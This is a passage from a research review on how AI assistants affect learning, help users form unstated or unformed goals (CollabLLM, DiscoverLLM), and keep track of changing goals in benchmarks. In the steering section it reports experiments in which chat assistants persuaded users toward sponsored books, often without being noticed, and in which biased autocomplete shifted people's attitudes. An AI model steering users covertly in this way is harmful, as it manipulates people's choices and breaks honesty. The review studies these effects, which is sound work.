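Neither null result rules out a small harm. The standard errors that Yu and Karatoprak Ersen report imply that the true effect of chat could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 fewer new arguments to 0.8 more. That range excludes a large loss on this measure, but people already know a lot about school uniforms, so there was little left for either tool to teach them. With only 20 students, Divekar and colleagues could have missed even a fairly large difference. Their accuracy result is also fragile, because it was the only significant one among seven grading criteria.

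Melumad and Yun's samples were large enough to detect small differences reliably, but their main measure, the advice people wrote, depends on effort as well as knowledge. Hedrih reports that people who used AI summaries put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Some may have known more than they wrote, especially since their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice. That would still matter to the friend asking about vegetables, but it is a different problem from not having learned.

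Time may explain part of the disagreement. Melumad and Yun's participants spent less time learning when they used AI. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study, chat users spent longer than search users (an average of 479 seconds against 329) and learned about as much. Divekar and colleagues found no significant difference in time or depth. So people may learn less from an assistant mainly when they stop sooner. *Learning by Chatting?* fits this explanation less well, because both groups had the same ten-minute minimum and the scores still tended to favour Google. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chat users may also have taken longer because they were reading long replies. An experiment that fixed the time for some participants and let others stop when they liked would help to settle whether time explains the difference.

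Earlier work supports the harm argument. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Stadler and colleagues in which students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used Google, but produced weaker arguments.

Research on education is more favourable. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses from 2025 link the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of trials, found that learning aids based on language models raised knowledge scores by about half a standard deviation across 12 studies. It rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a sizeable drop in scores.

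These findings don't contradict Melumad and Yun, because the trials compared AI with other teaching, not with web search. A tutor that sets exercises can help a nursing student even if a summary is a poor way to learn about gardening.

### How many sources, and how many views

Awareness of alternatives needs separate evidence, because a person can understand one option thoroughly without knowing that others exist. The number of sources someone consults is only a rough guide to this awareness, since six websites may all recommend the same heat pump, while one reply from an assistant could describe four ways to heat a house.

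In Divekar and colleagues' study, students visited an average of 5.5 websites when they used Google, but the essays they wrote afterwards were no broader than those they wrote after using ChatGPT. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study, chat users came up with at least as many new arguments as search users, and about two thirds of each group kept exactly the same opinion. So assistants don't seem to narrow what people can report on well-known subjects. But chat users tried fewer types of event in Allu and Kagan's events experiment, which suggests that the risk of narrowing is greater when people have to think of the options themselves.

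*Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, a five-person study, illustrates that looking widely and learning in detail do not always go together. Participants' prompts to Microsoft's Copilot were more varied than their Bing queries, but they grouped and labeled their notes more when using Bing. Three participants browsed widely with Bing and ended up with many perspectives but no focus. The other two narrowed their search early and ended up with fewer perspectives but more detailed examples.

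Outside the laboratory, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that using language models was associated with greater individual exploration of the web. They used browsing records from the measurement company Comscore to compare how people's browsing changed after they started using a language model with how it changed among people who hadn't yet started. This accounts for fixed differences between the two groups, but it can't rule out that people start using a language model because they have taken on something new, such as a course or a house move, which would have sent them to unfamiliar websites anyway.

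Each person can also explore more while people as a group become more alike. Melumad and Yun found that advice written after a web search varied more from person to person than advice written after an AI summary. If a thousand householders ask an assistant about heating, each may learn of a new option, but it may be the same option for all of them. This still benefits each individual, but it harms groups that rely on their members knowing different things, such as a research team or a panel of advisers.

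### Measuring what someone has learned

*Evolving Paradigms* lists nine ways to measure learning, from multiple-choice questions to mind maps. Four approaches are enough to show the main trade-offs.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before and after | Gains on a chosen set of facts or skills | Anything learned outside the questions |
| Scored summaries or essays | What people select and how they connect it | Knowledge they don't bother to write down |
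| Concept maps, in which people draw ideas and the links between them | How they organise the subject | Whether they can use it |
| Delayed tests | What lasts | How much came from the search and how much from later study |

A test before the search can also change the search, because people learn from its questions what to look for, so Yu and Karatoprak Ersen used open writing instead of a quiz. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments people gave before the search from the number they gave afterwards, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments. The researchers counted new arguments instead, though people may have known some of these all along.

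A test with fixed questions also has the same weakness as a test collection. If the questions are about heat pump prices, a householder who switched to researching insulation halfway through will do badly, even if they learned a great deal. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about the larger task, such as how to heat an old house cheaply, and by letting people explain what they would do and why.

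Asking people how much they learned is easier, but it can mislead, as satisfaction questionnaires can. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged than students who used traditional methods, but did worse on a test.

Delayed tests are rarer, and the existing ones don't compare assistants with web search. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied students who practised mathematics on an online system that inserted extra questions at random to check what they remembered. On questions answered under supervision and without AI, retention had fallen for the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve. The study compared different years and inferred AI use from students' behaviour, so other changes over the period may have contributed.

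Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after an AI-assisted lesson. They randomly assigned some to practise recalling the material at intervals and others to study with AI however they liked. Those who practised recall did better at the end. All had begun with the same kind of AI session, so a first-day test could not have shown this difference.

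#### When the assistant also writes the text

An essay's grade measures learning only if the learner wrote the essay. Divekar and colleagues let students use their notes but not ChatGPT while writing, and only four essays were mostly copied from the notes. In ordinary use, people keep the assistant open, so a polished brief may be no evidence of what the householder understands.

Researchers can grade the brief, then close the assistant and ask the householder to explain it. Better still, they can ask what should change if the loft turns out to be insulated already. A householder who has the document but doesn't understand it probably can't answer that, even though it takes only a sentence. Researchers can also ask which other options the householder considered, and repeat a few of the questions weeks later. Concept maps would work too, as long as people draw them without help, since an assistant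 can produce them.

Researchers could let people look up facts such as the size of a grant, since it may be unfair to take away a tool that people will always have. But people also need to know enough to notice when the assistant is wrong or has left something out. Researchers can test this with the assistant still open, by giving the householder a brief that contains a serious mistake and seeing whether they catch it before sending the brief to an installer.

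## Goals people have not stated and goals they have not formed

An assistant may not know what someone wants because the goal is unstated or unformed. An unstated goal is one the person has but hasn't told the assistant, as when a vegetarian asks for a restaurant and forgets to mention their diet. An unformed goal is one the person can form only after seeing possibilities.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a goal the user has not formed. Someone asks an assistant for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets a draft in a neutral, formal tone. It feels wrong, but they can't say why, so they ask for a "unique tone". The assistant asks what kind, and they aren't sure. The next draft is too emotional, and a toned-down version is too distant. They realise only after several more turns that they want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally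 revealing.

A clarifying question brings out the vegetarian's goal immediately but fails with the essay writer, who has no answer yet. So one way to tell an unstated goal from an unformed one is to ask the person directly, in words they understand, before showing them anything. If they can answer, they probably already had the goal, though people sometimes make up an answer on the spot.

The distinction applies to each part of a task separately. The essay writer had decided on the subject, might have had a word limit they forgot to mention, and had no idea what tone they wanted.

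Tests of clarifying questions often cover only goals that people have formed but not stated. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, a benchmark from November 2026, starts with complete requests and makes them vague, for example by changing "summarize" to "work on", so the missing detail always exists. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave a language model the person's true goals and had it answer other models' questions. This kind of test would not penalize an assistant for asking questions that people cannot answer, because the model standing in for the person always has the answer.

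### Learning to ask

Assistants seldom ask questions partly because training usually rewards one reply at a time, and a full answer tends to look more helpful than a question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply based on the conversation that followed. They had a program play the user and gave it a fixed hidden goal, such as an article to reproduce. For each possible reply, they simulated conversations over the next few turns and scored how close the results came to the goal, subtracting points for length and adding points for engaging the user. The reply's reward was the average of these scores.

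Under this scheme, clarifying questions often score well. In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. A standard model immediately wrote code that also removed common words, which the user did not want. The CollabLLM model's first reply was to ask about the user's preferences. The code scored higher when only the immediate reply was rated, but the questions scored higher when simulated future turns were included, because the user's answers led to code that worked.

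Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model. In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model. But it also asked for unnecessary clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%.

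CollabLLM's simulated user has a complete goal from the start, so the training mainly gives the model practice with unstated goals. The human participants also had a chance to start forming their goals before the chat, because they first answered some questions about their topic.

CollabLLM also makes suggestions, such as adding anecdotes to an article. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", so questions can sometimes help people form a goal. "Should the reader find out how ashamed you were?" gives the essay writer a possibility to accept or reject, while "What tone do you want?" gives them nothing to react to.

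### How DiscoverLLM works

Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that cannot state most of its goals at the start:

1. A language model takes a finished piece of work, such as a story, and lists specific requirements that it meets.
2. The model makes these requirements more and more general, then arranges them in trees with the broadest goals at the top. An average piece of work produced about 27 goals in five or six trees.
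3. The conversation begins with only a few of the broadest goals discovered. The simulated user can state a goal only once it is discovered.
4. After each reply, another model checks whether the reply asked about or showed a goal just below one already discovered. If it did, that goal becomes discovered too.
5. The reply earns one point for each newly discovered goal, minus a penalty for length of at most one point.

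In one version of the training, the penalty was 0.001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond the first 250. The reward was therefore

newly discovered goals − min(0.001 × tokens over 250, 1).

Suppose the simulated user wants a poem, and the tree runs from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". Only "an animal" is discovered at the start.

| Turn | The assistant's reply | Tokens | Newly discovered | Reward |
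|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which animal the poem should be about | 20 | Nothing | 0 |
| 2 | Writes a poem about a dog | 200 | A pet | 1 |
| 3 | Offers opening lines about a cat, a rabbit and a parrot | 450 | A cat | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The question at turn 1 fails because the simulated user knows only that it wants an animal. Asking "Would you like it to be about a pet?" would have worked because it names the next goal in the tree. The dog at turn 2 reveals "a pet", so the user can ask for a different pet but can't yet ask for a cat. The extra length at turn 3 lowers the score by 0.2 points, but a single poem about a rabbit would probably have earned no points.

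Near misses can also help. Each related option that doesn't match, such as the dog, counts towards a threshold that varies randomly between goals. When the total passes the threshold, the goal becomes "emerging", and the user can hint at it, for example by asking for a smaller animal. Further near misses can make it fully discovered. This models how people learn what they want partly by seeing options they don't want.

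### Asking questions or showing options

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. They compared the trained models with the same models without this training, the same models instructed to help users discover their goals, and CollabLLM, which is based on Llama. The scores below are the percentage of goals discovered in five turns, excluding goals that every model or no model revealed.

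| Model and task | Untrained | With instructions | CollabLLM | Best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.9 |

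Kim and colleagues report an overall improvement of around 10% over the best alternative, with conversations about a third shorter. Every conversation had five turns, so "shorter" means less text for the user to read.

Llama didn't improve at technical writing. Kim and colleagues think this is because the articles shared conventions that a draft had to meet first, and DiscoverLLM varied them. The table shows only the best of three or four training methods in each row, which makes the results look somewhat better. One method that did well elsewhere lowered Qwen's drawing score to 42.6, below the untrained model's score.

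The same instructions made Llama worse on all three tasks, while Qwen improved or stayed the same. In response to them, Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. Kim and colleagues explain CollabLLM's low scores the same way. They think its training taught it mainly to ask clarifying questions.

This result is partly built into the test, because its rules forbid simulated users from answering open questions. A real essay writer who is asked about tone might think for a minute and come up with something. The scores therefore show what happens when people can't answer, but not how often they can't. Kim and colleagues also tried DiscoverLLM with CollabLLM's kind of simulated user, which knows its goal from the start. DiscoverLLM did better than CollabLLM there too, so learning to show options doesn't seem to have made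 it worse at handling unstated goals.

They then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with DiscoverLLM, untrained Qwen or Qwen with instructions. DiscoverLLM users were slightly more satisfied on average than the other two groups, and 84% of them rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for untrained Qwen and 72% for Qwen with instructions. If the groups were the same size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people. No group used CollabLLM, so the study can't show whether real people do better with options than with questions.

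The participants' comments are more informative. People who used Qwen with instructions said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", but they also said it wasted time before starting. Some DiscoverLLM users said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or a bit standardised.

### Goals that change direction

DiscoverLLM's simulated user can't drop one question and take up another, as Bates's searcher can. Its goals only get more specific, which makes it closer to Kuhlthau's student, who narrows a topic. The whole tree of goals exists before the conversation begins. Like the questions in Cranfield II, the goals come from finished work, here stories and articles, so the end point is fixed and only the route to it varies.

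Kim and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. To check whether people abandon goals, they had a language model flag possible reversals in the 75 conversations, then reviewed each one themselves. They found real reversals in only four conversations, such as a change from fantasy to something "grounded in reality" or from free verse to rhyme.

That reasonably supports the assumption for short writing tasks. But participants took about 15 minutes on average and had little at stake, so they had few reasons to change their minds. Kim and colleagues also didn't count people who switched from one of the assistant's suggested directions to another. And looking for contradictory messages won't reveal a goal that someone gave up without saying so.

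Neither assumption holds for the householder who decided to insulate before buying a heat pump. They abandoned the plan to install one this year instead of making it more specific. A tree with a broader goal at the top, such as heating the house cheaply, could include insulation, but the householder would still have to give up a goal they had already stated.

They came to want to insulate first because of what they learned about pump sizes, not because they recognised a latent preference. If "insulate first" had appeared on a list of options before they learned this, they might well have ignored it. DiscoverLLM models people who recognise what they like when they see it, which fits choosing the tone of an essay better than making a decision that depends on facts.

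Even the essay writer may have had no latent preference for restraint. Kim and colleagues accept that people may start with no direction and construct their goals during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what those goals become. Their simulation leaves out this case, because the assistant can reveal only goals already in the tree.

### Help or steering?

In the simulation, the tree records what the user was going to want, so researchers can check whether the assistant found it. They have no such record for a real person. Suppose an assistant offers the essay writer a restrained draft, a comic one and an angry one, and the writer chooses the restrained draft and likes it. If the options had been lyrical, blunt and ironic, the writer might have chosen the blunt one and liked it just as much. The writer's satisfaction therefore can't show that the assistant served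 them well. The people who felt that DiscoverLLM had anticipated their thoughts may have been right, or they may have adopted its suggestions as their own.

#### Why it may be ordinary help

Anyone who helps with an unformed goal influences it. A librarian who suggests three novels influences what the reader wants, and few people would object. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

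Trying to rule out this influence creates other problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each one either could allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Kanwal and Tran point out that one especially cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. An assistant that followed it would leave the essay writer with the draft they didn't like.

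People's existing dispositions also limit how far an assistant can lead them. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) gives the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but is disposed to like sweet things. After tasting both chocolate and broccoli, the child will prefer chocolate. On this view, the essay writer learns from the drafts what they were already inclined to like.

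Some evidence from health research supports this. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* concludes that people's preferences between states of health may develop during questioning, but only for a minority. This finding may not apply to the essay writer, since most people have been ill but few have compared tones for a personal essay.

Seeing options can also help people form preferences that last. The review *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes an experiment by Hauser and colleagues in which people decided which of 30 realistic products they would consider buying. This reflection made them better at describing preferences that predicted which products they would consider a week later. But the researchers had picked the products at random, so nobody was steering the participants towards a particular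 one.

#### Why it may be steering

Psychologists have found that people often form a preference when asked about it. *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino in which people chose between two bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. After allowing for losses, both were worth nine chips on average. Of the people who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one, so their apparent preference depended on how the researchers asked.

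Two economists tried to discredit this finding and reproduced it instead. Others eventually eliminated the inconsistency in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for being inconsistent, none of which the essay writer has.

Kivetz and colleagues accept that people often construct preferences, but think laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much. They also say it is currently hard to test whether a particular choice came from a lasting disposition or from the situation. Part of the disagreement is about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* points out that it can mean that a preference changes with the context, and in that sense all preferences are constructed. The casino experiment shows that context matters, but someone whose choices vary with the context may still have lasting tastes.

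Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide more direct evidence about assistants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a large catalogue using either a search page or a chat assistant. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". The search page moved sponsored books towards the top, and one version of the chat listed them first. In three other versions, the assistant also tried to persuade people to choose them.

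| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chat that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat that tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, so people the assistant had persuaded seemed to value their books as much as anyone else. Chat users were more satisfied than search users. In the group with open persuasion and no labels, only 22% noticed any bias. A researcher who looked only at satisfaction and at how many people kept their books would have seen no sign that the assistant was steering participants.

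When participants learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, and most people did stick with their choice. But only about a third had kept their book at first, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of those people.

The experiment doesn't show that persuasion left people much worse off, since a fifth of a large catalogue probably includes many books that any given reader would enjoy. It provides little evidence about assistants without instructions to persuade, because listing the sponsored books first had no significant effect compared with the search page. Everyone's goal throughout was to pick a book, so the experiment doesn't show whether replies can give people entirely new goals.

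Steering can also affect opinions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI system that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and participants' own attitudes moved towards that side. Most participants didn't notice the bias.

Asking people why they like a result may not help either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI replies and explain their choice. On some trials, the page secretly showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. The essay writer would presumably pay more attention to an essay about their own life, but even a confident explanation of why a draft is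 right is weak evidence that they wanted it all along.

#### Telling them apart

Kanwal and Tran suggest judging an AI system partly by "reflective endorsement", or whether people stand by the outcome when they look back on it. This is better than a rating at the end of the chat because it gives people time to regret a choice. But the assistant may also have influenced the preferences they use to judge the outcome. Asking again after some time should reduce this problem, since Simon (2008) found evidence that the preferences people construct for one decision don't constrain their later ones. Telling people how the assistant chose the options, as Salvi and colleagues did, also helps.

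A more direct test would vary which drafts essay writers see first. If most writers ended up wanting restraint whichever drafts they saw, they probably already had that preference. If their goals followed the drafts, the assistant had shaped them. An assistant can shape goals without anyone intending it. Kim and colleagues found that even when their models offered several options, these often weren't varied enough to help. A writer who sees three similar drafts may never think of anything else.

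Even if the drafts shape the writer's goal, that may be harmless when the writer would be happy with either essay. It matters more when someone else profits from the choice, as a bookseller would, or when one choice has worse consequences. The householder's satisfaction with the plan to insulate first is weak evidence that the advice was good, and the cost of the work and later heating bills would be much better evidence.

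## Whether assistants keep up when the goal changes

When a householder decides to insulate before buying a heat pump, the assistant needs to switch from the heat pump to the loft and walls, while keeping what still applies, such as the size of the house. Helping someone form a new goal is of little use if the assistant then keeps working on the old one, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often do this.

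### Revealed, revised and switched

Tack and colleagues treat what a user wants as a task, such as finding a restaurant, plus its details, such as the city or cuisine. On this account, what the user wants can change in three ways during a conversation.

| Turn | What the person does | Kind of change | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a good restaurant in Manhattan | None yet | Search in Manhattan |
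| 2 | Mentions being vegan | A detail revealed | Add the diet to the search |
| 3 | Asks for Brooklyn instead | A detail revised | Replace Manhattan but keep the diet |
| 4 | Asks for a table for two on Friday | A switch of task | Stop searching and book, still vegan and still in Brooklyn |

Turn 2 only reveals an unstated goal. Turn 3 changes one detail of the goal, and turn 4 changes the task itself. Revealing a goal can be hard to distinguish from revising it. In Tack and colleagues' example, the person moves the search from New York to Brooklyn, which is part of New York, so an assistant could treat this as a correction or as extra detail.

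Tack and colleagues count both the next step of a plan and a departure from it as switches. The diner who books a table is carrying on with their evening, while the householder gave up a plan they had already described.

Models can also drift from a goal that hasn't changed. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that in several older models this drift levelled off instead of continuing to grow, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. In one of their tasks, a model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while later messages told it to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. They measured how well it kept to the original instructions. Someone testing whether models keep up with changing goals would instead want the model to follow the later messages, since they would count as revisions. Researchers have to decide which instructions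 take priority before they can say that a model has lost track.

### From one problem to seven messages

The earlier paper *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* covered only cases where the user reveals details gradually. The researchers cut complete problems into pieces and had a simulated user release at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the cut-up version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and may not mention the melting until several messages later.

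Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when the models received the whole problem at once to 65% when they received it in pieces over the conversation. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep relying on that answer after new details had made it wrong. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations.

Tack and colleagues wanted to add revisions and switches, which makes grading harder, because someone has to know the right answer to the changed request. They avoided writing new answers by working backwards from problems that already had them:

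1. A language model splits the original problem into a task and its details.
2. It invents false values for some details, which the user will give first and correct later.
3. It invents earlier tasks that share some details with the real one and lead up to it.
4. A program spreads all this over up to seven messages, with two changes of each kind, so that by the last message the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for.
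5. The original grader scores the final answer.

In one source problem, the model has to identify an ancient village inside a National Historic Landmark. The landmark dates back to 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet and lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. A conversation built from this problem could open with the user asking which landmarks near Santa Fe protect ancestral Pueblo sites. The user could then give the date as 1400, correct it to 1350 and finally ask for the village. The original grader still works because the answer hasn't changed.

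### Which changes cause the trouble

Tack and colleagues applied this to 200 grade-school maths problems, 100 database questions, 100 agentic search questions (which the model answers by running its own searches) and 50 software bugs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a single message and with six changes.

| Model | Maths | Database | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
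| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |

The zero scores in coding are weak evidence about whether models can follow a changed goal. Each model could make 100 tool calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a test, and several models, including GPT 5.1, used them all. In the coding runs that Tack and colleagues examined, fewer than 4% of calls ran or edited code, and the rest were spent looking around. They had doubled the limit for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which reached it more readily, and DeepSeek's performance then didn't drop. GPT 5.1 might have done much better with the same limit.

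The maths results are more informative because those problems need no tools. GPT 5.5's score fell by three points when two details were revealed and by two points after two revisions, but it dropped to 87.5% after two switches. Tack and colleagues also had GPT 5.1 state the user's current goal after each turn. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Models did better immediately after a switch than after further details had followed it, when they had to combine what still held from before with what was new. This is a problem for exploratory search, where users may switch goals, as the householder did in moving from heat pump to insulation.

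Conversation length alone didn't explain the loss. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on four-turn maths conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when the user repeated earlier messages to extend these to seven turns, but 82.0% on seven-turn conversations with six changes. Letting the model reason for longer before answering made no real difference.

Small differences in the table mean little. GPT 5.5's drop in coding amounts to three bugs out of 50. On search, it scored 46% when the user only revealed details but 57% when the user also revised and switched. Extra changes are unlikely to make the task easier, so chance probably accounts for some of that gap.

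Some of the maths conversations may also be ambiguous enough that a careful human reader would get them wrong. That would help explain why all nine models in the study got at least 95% of the single messages right, but only between 73.5% and 83% once the goal changed. Tack and colleagues used GPT 5.1 to check the invented details and tasks, which can't rule out this ambiguity. But brief training on such conversations raised a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 64% to 76%, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of its errors.

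Newer models did not always do better. From GPT 5.1 to 5.2 to 5.5, scores on maths with changes went from 82% to 83% to 80.5%, while search scores rose from 34% to 50% to 57%. Labs have since released stronger models, but these results are too mixed to predict their scores.

### Requirements that no longer apply

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the model used outdated information or made some other mistake. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built the benchmark IntentFlux to focus on outdated information. Their simulated user gives values that it later replaces and requirements that it later withdraws. They kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, so a model that still follows it can't pass by luck. The last message asks for the answer without restating what the user now wants.

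Eight models attempted 125 tasks in coding, maths, databases, tool use, summarising and describing data. In the hardest condition, the share of fully correct solutions was 34 to 45 percentage points lower than when the model got the final request in one message. Claude Opus 4.7's share, for example, fell from 59.2% to 18.4%.

Those figures understate the drop on tasks the models could do. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on the 42 of 125 tasks that involved summarising or describing data, even when given a single message. On the other 83, the share it got fully correct fell from about 95% to 40%.

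The hardest conversations were also long, averaging around 37 turns in a larger calibration set, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control for length with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. They gave it the final request in the first message, then had the user repeatedly confirm that nothing had changed, for as many turns as in the conversations with changes. On a 0-to-1 scale with partial credit, the model scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the long conversations without changes and 0.469 in those with changes. Length therefore accounted for only a small part of the drop.

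Outdated requirements may not explain the whole remaining gap. In the control, nothing changes, but the model also gets every detail at once. Some of the loss in the other conversations could therefore come from having to collect details scattered over many messages, the problem found in the snowball experiment. Maths was an exception. The model scored 0.667 on those 21 problems in both kinds of long conversation, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model committing to an answer too early.

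The models often correctly dropped a requirement when the user withdrew it. When the user replaced one, a common error in tool-use tasks was to put the new value in the wrong place, such as booking a restaurant for seven people at two o'clock instead of two people at seven.

### Keeping a list of what still holds

Software for long conversations often summarises the earlier messages. Zhang and colleagues compared this with StateForge, a system in which a second model updates a list of current requirements after every message. The second model deletes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. StateForge then inserts the updated list just before the user's latest message. The researchers tested both approaches on conversations of medium difficulty, in runs separate from the length control.

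| What Qwen3.5-122B had to work from | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary | 0.354 |
| A compacted history | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a correct list | 0.549 |
| One message with the final request | 0.778 |

Summarising did little because a summary can preserve both an old value and its replacement, leaving the model to work out which is current. It can also preserve advice based on the old value. Suppose an assistant recommends a large heat pump for the draughty house, and the householder then decides to insulate. A good summary would include the recommendation, but the pump is now too large, even though the householder never mentioned its size.

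Even with a completely correct list, the model scored well below its single-message score. Tack and colleagues found the same with GPT 5.5 on database questions. It scored 65% after two switches and 75% when the current goal was restated at every turn, compared with 80% for a single message. Models therefore have trouble both working out the current goal and acting on it while old goals are still in the conversation.

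The list itself may not be what helped. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model a plain recap of the conversation, using as much computation as StateForge. One version of the recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. A person can get some of this benefit without special software by restating everything they want before asking for the final result. When a simulated user did this at the end of tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel, the partial-credit score rose from 0.594 to 0.720, about the same as when the goal had not changed, but the share of tasks done perfectly stayed at 19%.

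#### Showing the list to the person

People lose track of their requests too. Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built OnGoal, a chat interface that lists the user's goals and marks whether each reply met, contradicted or ignored them. Twenty people used either OnGoal or a plainer version to write an article for two imaginary bosses, one who wanted conversational language and one who wanted formal, technical language. Each boss had three demands, and every participant could see all six.

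OnGoal users rated the task as less mentally demanding than people with the plain version did (2.7 against 3.9) and reported less effort in reviewing the conversation (2.0 against 3.2 out of 5). Some used the explanations to rewrite a request that the model had misread, while people with the plain version often repeated their first prompt. But the model's replies met about as many of the six demands with OnGoal (3.7 on average) as without it (3.8), by the system's own count.

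They still rated the replies as meeting their goals better, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1. The explanations may have helped them notice things they had missed, as one participant said, or the green marks may have persuaded them. They rated the marks' accuracy only 2.9 out of 5, and one person described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". The study had ten people per group, too few to tell which happened.

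The six demands were fixed, and Coscia and colleagues switched off the buttons for adding goals and marking them complete. The study therefore shows that a visible list makes several fixed goals easier to manage. A list could help even more when goals change, because the person could cross out an old one, but it could also make the old goals look settled and discourage the person from changing their mind.

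### Users who don't announce the change

A list helps only if it includes the new goal. In the two benchmarks discussed so far, the user announces each change with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that". In Drift-Bench++, the benchmark from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user may change its goal without saying so. It also starts with a flawed request and has limited patience. Every question from the assistant uses up some patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little remains, the assistant has to act on what it knows.

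Some changes to the user's goal follow from the assistant's questions. If it asks about colour, for example, the user may choose a different one. Other changes become possible as the user loses patience. Both kinds come from the same limited set, so asking more questions doesn't increase the total number of changes.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed when the goal stayed the same, then when it could change.

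| How the assistant works | Online shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks questions | 61.6 → 52.5 | 73.4 → 49.9 | 56.9 → 46.6 |
| Asks whatever it likes | 62.5 → 54.8 | 86.9 → 67.6 | 62.5 → 55.3 |
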